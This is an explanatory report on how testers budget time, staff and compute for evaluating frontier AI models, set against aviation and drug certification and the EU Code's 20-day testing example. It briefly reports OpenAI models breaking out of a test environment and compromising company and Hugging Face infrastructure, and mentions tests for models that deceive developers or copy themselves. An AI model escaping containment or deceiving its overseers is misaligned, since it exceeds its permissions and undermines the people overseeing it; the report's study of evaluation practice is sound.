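# Setting evaluation time and compute against the release schedule of frontier AI models

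## What an evaluation budget contains and how often frontier models are released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a new model, these companies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards can stop it from doing. An evaluation budget is the calendar time, specialist hours, computing power and money that a tester sets aside to evaluate one model. The evaluations have to fit into the release cycle, the time between one model and the same developer's next, which for the leading companies is now weeks or a few months.

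### What developers test, and in what order

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they test for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that also tests frontier models. Most of the policies cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with making biological weapons. Some developers add other dangers, such as a model that copies itself from server to server or pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own.

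Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, have both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

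A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for a determined user, so much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means using prompting, tooling and tuning to bring out the model's full ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The question set needs little besides compute, but the trials can go only as fast as their human participants work.

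Behavioural tests check for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar faults. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about the same as in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected a similar result for Fable 5 because the two products share one underlying model. This inference saves a good deal of testing, but it depends on the assumption that the difference in safeguards does not affect behaviour.

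The safeguards need separate tests. Fable 5 has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on its outputs), and a request that triggers a filter goes to Opus 4.8 instead. The Decoder reported that Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below five percent. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the switch occurred in about eight percent of the tasks in its own test suite, mostly on science questions. Evaluators' questions can therefore trigger the filters more often than ordinary use does.

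The developer's own staff run most of these tests. External evaluators, such as government institutes and independent research organisations, run others, and early customers and benchmarking companies try the model for their own purposes. Outside testing depends on access. Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, and according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, independent testers therefore could not evaluate it.

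METR found that nine of the twelve policies have provisions on when to test, typically during training, before deployment and after it. The thresholds put the work in a rough order. Developers first test checkpoints, saved versions of the model from partway through training, to see whether the model is approaching a threshold. Once a nearly finished checkpoint exists, evaluators try to elicit its full abilities and compare the results with the thresholds. The developer needs that comparison to know which safeguards the model requires, and testers can try to break the safeguards only once they are in place. External evaluators join for an evaluation window, the days between their first access and the date their findings are due. The developer then decides whether to release the model, publishes its results in a report called a system card, and keeps monitoring the model in use. Training may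 continue during testing, so the checkpoint tested can differ from the model released, and careful testers repeat at least part of the work on the later version.

### Calendar time, staff time, compute and money

Money buys the other three resources at very uneven rates. Running Fable 5 once through Humanity's Last Exam, a long set of expert-level questions, costs about $2,174, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. A laboratory could repeat that a hundred times for roughly one engineer's yearly pay. The questions are independent, so a tester with enough computing capacity can run them all at once and have the answers the same day.

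The research group Epoch AI built the MirrorCode test with METR. In it, a model rebuilds a real computer program from scratch, and some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models work on it alone for weeks at a time, and the best had scored 56% by July. An evaluator with more money can run all the programs in parallel, but each run still takes weeks because every step builds on the one before.

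Faster hardware shortens only part of an evaluation run. OpenAI sells an "Ultrafast" mode that produces text up to 4.5 times as fast as the standard one and uses up a customer's allowance sooner, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. At that rate, a three-week run would take just under five days if it consisted entirely of the model generating text. Compiling code and waiting for other software would take as long as before.

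Staff time is hard to buy at short notice. Somebody has to design the tasks, fix the tooling when a new model breaks it, and read enough transcripts to tell a real failure from a fault in the test. Someone who joins in the second week of a three-week window will not do much of this. Compute is also limited inside a developer, because evaluations use the same chips as training and paying customers.

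### How the token count adds up

Compute is the easiest of the four to put into a formula. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than a word, and the number of tokens gives a fair first measure of the computing work. Over a year:

yearly evaluation tokens = releases × checkpoints tested per release × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

A developer that makes 5 releases a year and tests 3 checkpoints of each on 100 tasks, with 10 attempts per task and 20 million tokens per attempt, would use 5 × 3 × 100 × 10 × 20 million = 300 billion tokens a year, or 60 billion per release. These round numbers are illustrative, and the task count is modest.

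The cost depends heavily on the kind of token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's prices per million tokens as $40 for text the model writes, $8 for text it reads, and $0.40 for text it re-reads from a stored copy. At those rates, 300 billion tokens cost $12 million if the model writes them all and $120,000 if it re-reads them all. Long autonomous tasks involve a lot of re-reading, so the true figure is somewhere in between. A developer testing its own model pays its own running costs rather than the list price.

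The formula also separates tasks and attempts, which a tester can run in parallel, from the tokens within an attempt, which the model has to write one after another. At 100 tokens a second, for example, a model needs about 2.3 days to write 20 million tokens in one attempt, no matter how many machines are available.

The developer decides on releases and checkpoints, and an external evaluator has to work with those decisions. The test designer chooses the number of attempts based on the precision wanted. If a model solves a task with probability p, the standard error of the success rate over n attempts is √(p(1−p)/n). For a task the model solves half the time, ten attempts give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and halving it takes forty attempts. Releases, checkpoints and the number of attempts all depend little on how capable the model is.

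The other two factors do grow with capability. Each new threshold that models approach adds its own set of tasks, as self-improvement now does at OpenAI. Tokens per attempt rise because stronger models can make use of longer attempts, though on a fixed set of tasks the number can fall from one model to the next. For example, on OpenAI's internal test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 22% fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra and scored higher.

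### How often new models appear

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, it measured how long each top-scoring model had held the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of those 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

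The count treats any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In the July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, but in Epoch AI's 1 September scores, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71. On the later scores, the count since GPT-4 is again 17, but Fable 5 is now the seventeenth and one earlier leader is no longer on the list. The median completed lead is 48 days, though individual leads vary a lot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lasted only 16 days.

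Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June and still held it in mid-August, when the September list ends. Between those dates, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. None of these models set a new record, but somebody still had to test them all.

Autumn also brought four flagship models from three developers in under three months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). These cannot simply be added to the 17, because Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model on 4 November. On Artificial Analysis's own composite index, Fable 5.2 led in mid-November with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and the September Astra at about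 57. A count of leaders on that index would therefore leave out GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it was a clear advance for OpenAI.

For a developer's budget the more useful number is the gap between its own models. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, estimated it in order to set one parameter of a simulation of the benchmark market. They took 20 benchmarks from Epoch AI's archive and, for each pairing of developer and benchmark, noted every date on which the developer beat its own previous best. They then averaged the gaps between those dates. They left out four benchmarks on which new entries arrive far faster than new flagship models, and for three that models had nearly maxed out they used only the period before that happened. The results for the five developers that have led the field since 2023 were:

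| Developer | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) | Advances observed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 127 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 117 | 17 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 23 | 8 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 74 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 47 | 9 |

OpenAI's mean is far above its median because a few benchmarks went a long time without an advance. Dave and colleagues point out that Meta's slower pace partly reflects limited coverage. The typical gap ranged from about 2.5 months in reasoning to 3.3 months on the composite index when the data were grouped by subject instead of developer and included three Chinese and European companies.

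A median of 2.57 months means between four and five advances a year, so the 5 releases in the worked example are close to OpenAI's actual pace. Together, the five medians imply roughly 19 advances a year, so an external evaluator that wanted to test each of them would have a new one about every three weeks. This probably undercounts releases, since a model that fails to beat its predecessor on a given benchmark isn't counted as an advance there.

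### Why releases are hard to count

A direct count of releases depends on what is treated as a separate model. Epoch AI's September list has 11 OpenAI models for 2026 up to mid-August. They came out on 6 dates, carry 4 version numbers (GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6) and include 3 that set a record on the index. At 60 billion tokens per release, evaluation for those months takes 180 billion tokens if only the 3 record-setting models count and 660 billion if all 11 do. Anthropic's count appears simpler, with 7 models on 7 dates, although the list includes Fable 5 and omits Mythos 5. Each model also has settings for how long it thinks before it answers, and Epoch AI's July data contain at least five such versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

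Safeguards blur the boundaries further because Fable 5 hands some requests to Opus 4.8. Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the combination that customers use, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who made different choices.

Upgrades within a generation raise the same difficulty over time. Outsiders cannot judge from a version number how much a model has changed. OpenAI released Astra, the first GPT-6 model, in September, moved Sol to version 6.1 a few weeks later at its developer conference, and moved both to 6.2 in November.

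Many launches also come in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations and planned to open it to paying subscribers over the following days, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI plans to loosen this restriction gradually for vetted specialists. The underlying model stays the same throughout, but the safeguards that need testing differ between groups of users.

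A count of releases omits models that never reach the public. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of the company's own infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI had never meant to release, played a main part. OpenAI's own policy does extend to unreleased models, since it requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

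## How aviation and medicine budget tests for new designs and for changes

AI developers mostly decide how much to test a model and which updates need fresh tests. Makers of aircraft and medicines have less freedom because a regulator must approve their products before release. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and many medical devices. Both agencies use certification-style budgeting, in which rules fix the tests, time and resources in advance and the product is released only once the work is complete.

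### Testing a new aircraft type

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. Section 21.17 of the aviation regulations (*Designation of applicable regulations*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations) generally requires the design to meet the requirements in force on the date of the application, even if the FAA tightens them later. A manufacturer can choose to follow a newer version of one requirement, but it must then also meet any other new requirement that the FAA considers directly related.

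The freeze lasts five years for transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, and three years for other types. The FAA can allow longer if the manufacturer shows when it applies that the design needs it. When the time runs out, the manufacturer can file a new application or extend the old one and accept a later date for the requirements. For example, if a manufacturer applied in January 2020 and received its airliner certificate in January 2027, the aircraft would have to meet the requirements in force on a date no earlier than January 2022.

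The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on the work. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. In the first, the FAA appoints a project manager and decides how many staff the project needs. In the second, it sets the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover adequately, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which must give the same level of safety as the existing rules.

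The third phase produces the certification plans. For each regulation, the manufacturer states whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA checks that the methods are sound, sets the criteria for passing, and agrees on a schedule with milestones. Building, testing, design approval and production approval follow. Both sides therefore know the tests and the passing criteria long before the official test flights begin.

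The flight-test rule, section 21.35 in the eCFR, requires the manufacturer to do four things before official flight tests begin: show that the structure meets the requirements, complete the ground tests, confirm that the aircraft matches its drawings, and give the FAA a report of its own test flights. The manufacturer then makes two kinds of official flight. The first kind shows compliance with the requirements. The rule sets no number of hours for these flights, but the manufacturer must make every one the FAA finds necessary.

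The second kind checks that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly, and for this the rule does set a minimum. An aircraft with a type of turbine engine that no certificated aircraft has used before must fly at least 300 hours, and other aircraft at least 150. At five flying hours a day, those minimums would take 60 and 30 days respectively. Gliders and some small, slow aeroplanes are exempt. The UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two minimums. Engines also have their own tests, such as the 150 hours of running in the eCFR's *Endurance test*.

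These 150 hours are a small part of the evidence for an aircraft's safety, and a fixed minimum is workable because most of the rest comes from analysis. If a fault has a fixed chance of appearing in each hour, 150 hours without it show with 95% confidence only that it appears less than about once in 50 hours. The FAA's standard for failures that would destroy an airliner is roughly one in a billion flying hours, and confirming that by flight alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Manufacturers instead calculate how often components fail and how the failures combine, and they use the flights to catch more ordinary faults.

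The FAA also controls which version it tests. Once the manufacturer has shown that an aircraft matches its design, it cannot change the aircraft before the FAA tests it unless the FAA agrees. AI evaluators often have no such assurance about the checkpoints they test. If a test flight reveals a fault that would make further data meaningless, the manufacturer has to correct the fault before testing continues.

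A new aircraft type typically takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. Provisional certificates allow limited use before then. A Class II provisional certificate, for transport aircraft, requires at least 100 hours of prototype flight and lasts 12 months. The manufacturer must already hold a certificate for another transport aircraft, and the official flight tests must be in progress.

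### How many patients, and for how long

For medicines, the test budget is a number of patients and a length of treatment. The main standard for safety data on long-term drugs is ICH E1, which regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1994. It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The standard appears in the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), and the European Medicines Agency still lists it as current in *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

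| Length of treatment | Patients | Highest event rate still plausible if none of them has the event |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | about 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

The last column is calculated as follows, and its bottom figure matches the guideline's. If each patient has a probability p of suffering a given harm, the probability that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 patients, this falls to 5% when p is about 3%. If nobody in the one-year group is harmed, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3%. For larger groups, dividing 3 by the number of patients gives nearly the same upper limit.

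Most side effects first appear within the first few months, so the six-month group shows whether the common ones become more or less frequent with time. The one-year group is included because a few serious effects may start later. The guideline does not require trials to measure harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of occurring at least once among 1,500 patients, but doctors could rarely tell from one case whether the drug had caused it.

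Regulators can adjust the numbers. They may want more patients or longer treatment if animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, or if the drug's benefit is small. They may accept fewer patients if the condition is rare. When the guideline came out, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor drugs after approval. The guideline is not legally binding, and some medicines have been approved without meeting its numbers.

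A company with enough money can treat all its patients at once, but it cannot shorten a year of treatment. ICH E1 reduces the delay by letting most companies apply with six months of data. In the United States and Japan they must add the one-year data before approval, while the European Union lets them add it afterwards.

### Review deadlines and the fees behind them

The FDA then reviews the data. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. These periods start after a 60-day check of whether the application is complete, so a company usually waits about 12 months from the day it applies for a standard review, or 8 for a priority review. If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays unapproved and the company has to keep waiting.

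ICH E1 can cancel out the advantage of a priority review, because in the United States a priority application has to contain the one-year safety data from the start. Suppose the last patients needed for the safety data begin treatment on the same day for a standard drug and a priority drug. The standard drug's company can apply after six months and expect a decision at about 18 months. The priority drug's company applies after 12 months and gets its decision at about 20. The guideline doesn't cover drugs for life-threatening diseases, so this affects only some priority drugs.

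Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to performance goals, including these deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current version runs to September 2027. The FDA negotiates its commitments for each period with industry and sets them out in a letter.

The FDA calculates the application fee each year, and its *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the calculation for 2026. The law set a base of $1.434 billion. The FDA added 5.03% for inflation and smaller sums for hiring and other commitments, which brought the total to $1.556 billion. Application fees must supply 20% of this, or about $311 million. Over the previous ten years, companies submitted an average of 66.469 full-fee applications a year, counting each half-fee application as half.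 Dividing $311 million by that number gives an application fee of $4,682,003.

The other 80% comes from a yearly fee on each approved product, which was $442,213 in 2026. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, both fees fell for 2027, to $4,600,753 and $416,857. FDA budget slides still show the target for total revenue rising over the five-year period, from $1.310 billion in 2023 to an estimated $1.634 billion in 2027.

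The calculation includes a forecast of the work. The FDA uses statistical models to predict how many submissions of each kind will arrive, and staff time records to work out how many reviewers they will need. Managers check whether the FDA could use more money that year, and the FDA then converts any extra posts into dollars. For 2026 this adjustment was zero, because the FDA expected to cover new staff from the revenue already planned. Increases from one year also carry over into the next. The base for 2027, as reported in RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, is $1,515,410,160, which equals the 2026 figure after most of the adjustments.

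Most of the submissions are for changes to existing drugs. In 2024 the FDA's two centres for drugs and biological products received 127 new applications and 4,685 supplements, which are requests to approve a new use, a change to the label or a change in manufacturing. There were about 37 supplements for each new application, though a typical supplement takes far less work. Supplements carry no application fee, so yearly product fees pay for most of the work of reviewing them, however many changes companies make. Product fees also provide steadier income than application fees. The number of full-fee applications fell from about 82 in 2015 to 45 in 2022, so a system that relied on them alone would have lost almost half its revenue.

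The FDA increasingly depends on fees from the companies it regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* reports that fee revenue across the agency rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2026, while money from Congress rose by about 2%. The design of the drug fees limits the risk that this dependence will influence approvals. A company pays when it applies, gets no refund merely because the FDA rejects the drug, and can usually resubmit it without paying again. An extra approval doesn't raise the FDA's target income either, because the total is set first and then divided among the products. The fees could still give industry influence over the deadlines, since companies help negotiate them.

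Another weakness is that the funding can lapse. The FDA keeps 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs in reserve and expected to end fiscal year 2025 with 10.28 weeks. BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, says the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers when earlier versions of the law were close to expiring. BIO has an interest in renewal, but the risk is plausible because the agency spends over 60% of its drug-review budget on pay and benefits.

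### Changing an approved aircraft

The FAA classifies a change to a certified aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again requires a new type certificate.

Between these extremes, the changed product rule (section 21.101, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*) determines which requirements apply. The change and every area it affects must normally meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies to make the change. The manufacturer can use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect that part of the aircraft, or if meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or add little to safety. Even then, the requirements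 cannot be older than those in the original certificate.

Suppose a manufacturer lengthens an airliner that the FAA certified in 2005. If the FAA finds the change significant, the longer fuselage and everything it affects, perhaps including the brakes and emergency exits, must meet current requirements. A radio that works exactly as before only has to meet the 2005 requirements. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or construction principles, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must also consider the change together with relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the newer requirements by splitting a big change into small steps.

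The FAA says an amended certificate typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for a new type. This saving depends on someone correctly identifying which parts of the aircraft each change affects, including any the manufacturer makes late in the project.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

That judgement failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing applied for an amended certificate in January 2012, based on the certificate of the previous 737 generation, and the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. The FAA's current account describes the MAX's changes from the older design as major, while the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* gives the same account but calls the changes minor.

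The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees and act repeatedly, and a false reading from one sensor could trigger it.

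FAA pilots tested MCAS in flight. Boeing had simulated MCAS moving the stabiliser at the wrong time, and it concluded that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. But the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these simulations had left out the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The same failure would set off several cockpit warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the warnings and the stabiliser movement together.

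The FAA later explained that the extension to low speeds had not triggered a new safety assessment because high-speed flight was considered the most critical case. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it wanted airlines to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS.

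Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false sensor reading set off MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares two sensors and acts only once each time they detect the problem, and the FAA required simulator training.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including later changes to them. The Act also tightened the FAA's control over delegation, under which a manufacturer's employees do part of the certification work for the agency. In 2022 the FAA required manufacturers with this authority to investigate and report any attempt to interfere with those employees. In February 2024 a panel of 24 experts required by the Act made 53 recommendations to Boeing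 and the FAA.

The FAA has hardly amended the changed product rule itself. The rule's amendment history lists nothing between December 2016 and February 2024, when the FAA introduced fuel-efficiency standards. The reforms make the FAA more likely to hear about a late change, but it still has to judge whether the change is significant.

### Approving software changes in advance

AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that reads scans, can change much more often than aircraft. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model can easily be such a change. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. A manufacturer that follows its plan can then make the changes listed in it without a new submission. The FDA published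 final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

In a simplified, invented example, a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the FDA has approved it for scanners from one manufacturer, brand A. The company's plan lists two changes: retraining the model on more scans and extending it to scanners from brand B. For each brand, the new version must pass a test on scans that the company kept out of training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds it finds must be at least 90%. The new version must also meet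 a similar limit on false alarms, and it does so for both brands.

A year later, the company retrains the model. On 400 brand A scans with bleeding, it finds 376, or 94%. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400), about 1.2 percentage points, so the lower end of the interval is about 91.7%, which passes. On 100 brand B scans with bleeding, the software finds 92. This fails even though 92% is above 90%, because the lower end of the interval is about 86.7%.

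The company can release the update for brand A, record the test results and tell users what has changed. For brand B, it has to improve the model or collect more evidence. If the true rate is 92%, it would need about 707 scans with bleeding, seven times as many as it had. To have the software also detect blocked arteries, the company would need a new FDA submission, since that is a new medical use outside the plan.

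Under the plan, the FDA reviews changes before the company makes them, and the pass mark is fixed before the company knows the results. This works for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test in a known way. A plan could have required Boeing to retest MCAS if its range grew, but only if someone had thought to list that change.

### Why fixed budgets work in these industries

Long tests are practical in aviation mainly because design cycles are slow. A new aircraft takes five years to develop, so requirements can stay frozen for that long without becoming badly outdated. The aircraft may then stay in production for decades, which makes even a long test a modest part of its life.

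The test methods are also stable. Regulators still use patient numbers they agreed on in 1994, and the flight-test rule dates from 1964, with later amendments. Companies can therefore plan years ahead, and regulators can compare a new product with many earlier ones. AI evaluators have to replace tests much more often because models reach the top scores on old ones.

Fixed minimums depend on past experience of how products fail. The patient numbers in ICH E1 are reasonable because most side effects appear early, and the guideline requires more data when there is a specific reason to expect late ones. Aircraft engineers have long records of how engines, sensors and structures fail. Special conditions cover new features, but someone first has to notice that a feature is new in a way that affects safety. On the MAX, the assumption about how pilots would react was wrong, and more hours of normal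 flying would have been unlikely to reveal the error.

The law gives the FAA time to test aircraft. A manufacturer has to allow any inspection or test the FAA needs to determine compliance, and it does not get a type certificate until the FAA is satisfied. If the FAA lacked these powers, a minimum number of test hours would be little more than a recommendation when a competitor was about to launch.

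Funding also has to grow with the workload. The FDA's forecasts and fees let it hire reviewers before applications pile up. The FAA delegates work to manufacturers, which gives it more engineers who know the design, but the 737 MAX showed the risk of relying on people whose employer wants the product approved.

### What approval costs in time

The delay from regulation is easier to see for medicines than for aircraft. Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, but much of that time goes on design, construction and test flights that the manufacturer would need anyway. A drug company has usually finished its main trials when it applies, so most of the 8 to 12 months of review is extra waiting for the company and, if the drug is useful, for patients.

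Regulators have accepted some risk to shorten these waits. A provisional certificate allows limited use of an aircraft before its tests are complete, and the European Union can approve a drug for long-term use before the one-year safety data are available. Predetermined plans shorten the wait most, because a software update that passes the agreed tests needs no new FDA decision.

Even the shorter waits would be long for frontier AI. At the median pace Dave and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, the company would make about four benchmark advances during a ten-month drug review and 14 to 23 during the three to five years that an amended aircraft certificate takes.

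## The case for a fixed minimum test period before release

Supporters of a fixed minimum want every major model to get at least a stated amount of testing time, staff and compute, and its release to wait until the testers have finished. The test period would be far shorter than a drug review. The best-known figure, 20 business days (about four weeks), comes from a European Union code of practice and is a little over a third of OpenAI's median gap between benchmark advances.

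### Why fix the period in advance

Competition gives each developer a reason to shorten its tests if nobody fixes their length. The developer bears the full loss from a delayed launch, while much of the benefit of careful testing goes to other people. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that in-house teams and external evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely.

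Suppose two competing developers each choose between a 5-day and a 20-day test. The longer test is worth 2 points to each of them because it prevents some embarrassing failures after launch. Launching first gains a developer 3 points, and launching second loses it 3. If both test for 20 days, neither gains a lead and each gets 2 points. If both test for 5 days, each gets nothing. If only one takes the short test, it gets 3 points and its rival gets 2 − 3 = −1. Each developer scores one point more with the short test whatever its rival does, so both choose it and get nothing. A 20-day minimum for both would leave each with 2 points.

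The example holds only if a developer values a lead more than the longer test. If the test were worth 4 points, both developers would choose 20 days without any rule. Leads at the frontier are short enough for a few weeks to matter. The median completed lead on Epoch AI's index is 48 days, and extending the test from 5 to 20 business days adds 21 calendar days, or 44% of the median lead.

Thorough testing also has stages that money can shorten only so far. Evaluators have to adapt their tools to the new model, run the tasks, read the transcripts, fix whatever went wrong and run the tasks again. Suppose preparation takes three days and writing up the findings takes one. A 5-day window then leaves one day for testing and a 20-day window leaves 16, so making the window four times as long gives evaluators 16 times as long to test.

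Skipping repairs to a test tends to make a model look safer than it is. If a tool crashes halfway through a task, or the model refuses a question it could have answered, the score falls for reasons unrelated to ability. Extra time can also correct errors in the other direction, because evaluators who can re-run their tests are less likely to overstate a danger (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

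Finally, a test period known in advance is easier to plan for. An external evaluator can book specialists and compute before the model arrives, and the developer can put the end date into its launch schedule, much as drug companies plan around the FDA's review targets. Charnock and colleagues also expect common standards to reduce the time that companies and evaluators spend negotiating terms.

### The 20 business days in the EU Code

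The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that do not sign it must still obey the Act, but can show this by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on testing, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them.

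Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. Every signatory must assess four of the systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

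Because the 20-day figure is only an example, it works as a default that is open to argument in either direction. A signatory could argue that ten days are enough for a familiar test of a lesser risk, and an evaluator with a new method for testing a severe risk could argue that 20 are too few. The FAA's 150 flying hours are much less open to argument.

The Code requires "adequate" compute, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, but sets no minimum number of chips, tokens or testers. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, so a budget that allows only one run of each test would fall short. Staffing must also be adequate, though a developer may accept an external evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is. Teams must also get engineering support, partly to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The appendix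 lists three signs of a qualified tester: a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and well-regarded test method, or three years of work in the field.

These provisions cover the developer's own teams and the external evaluators. A signatory normally has to involve external evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already judged safe, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that starts looking only when the model is ready could spend 20 business days on the search and another 20 on the tests. That would take eight of the roughly eleven weeks in OpenAI's median gap, which is a strong reason to appoint evaluators during training.

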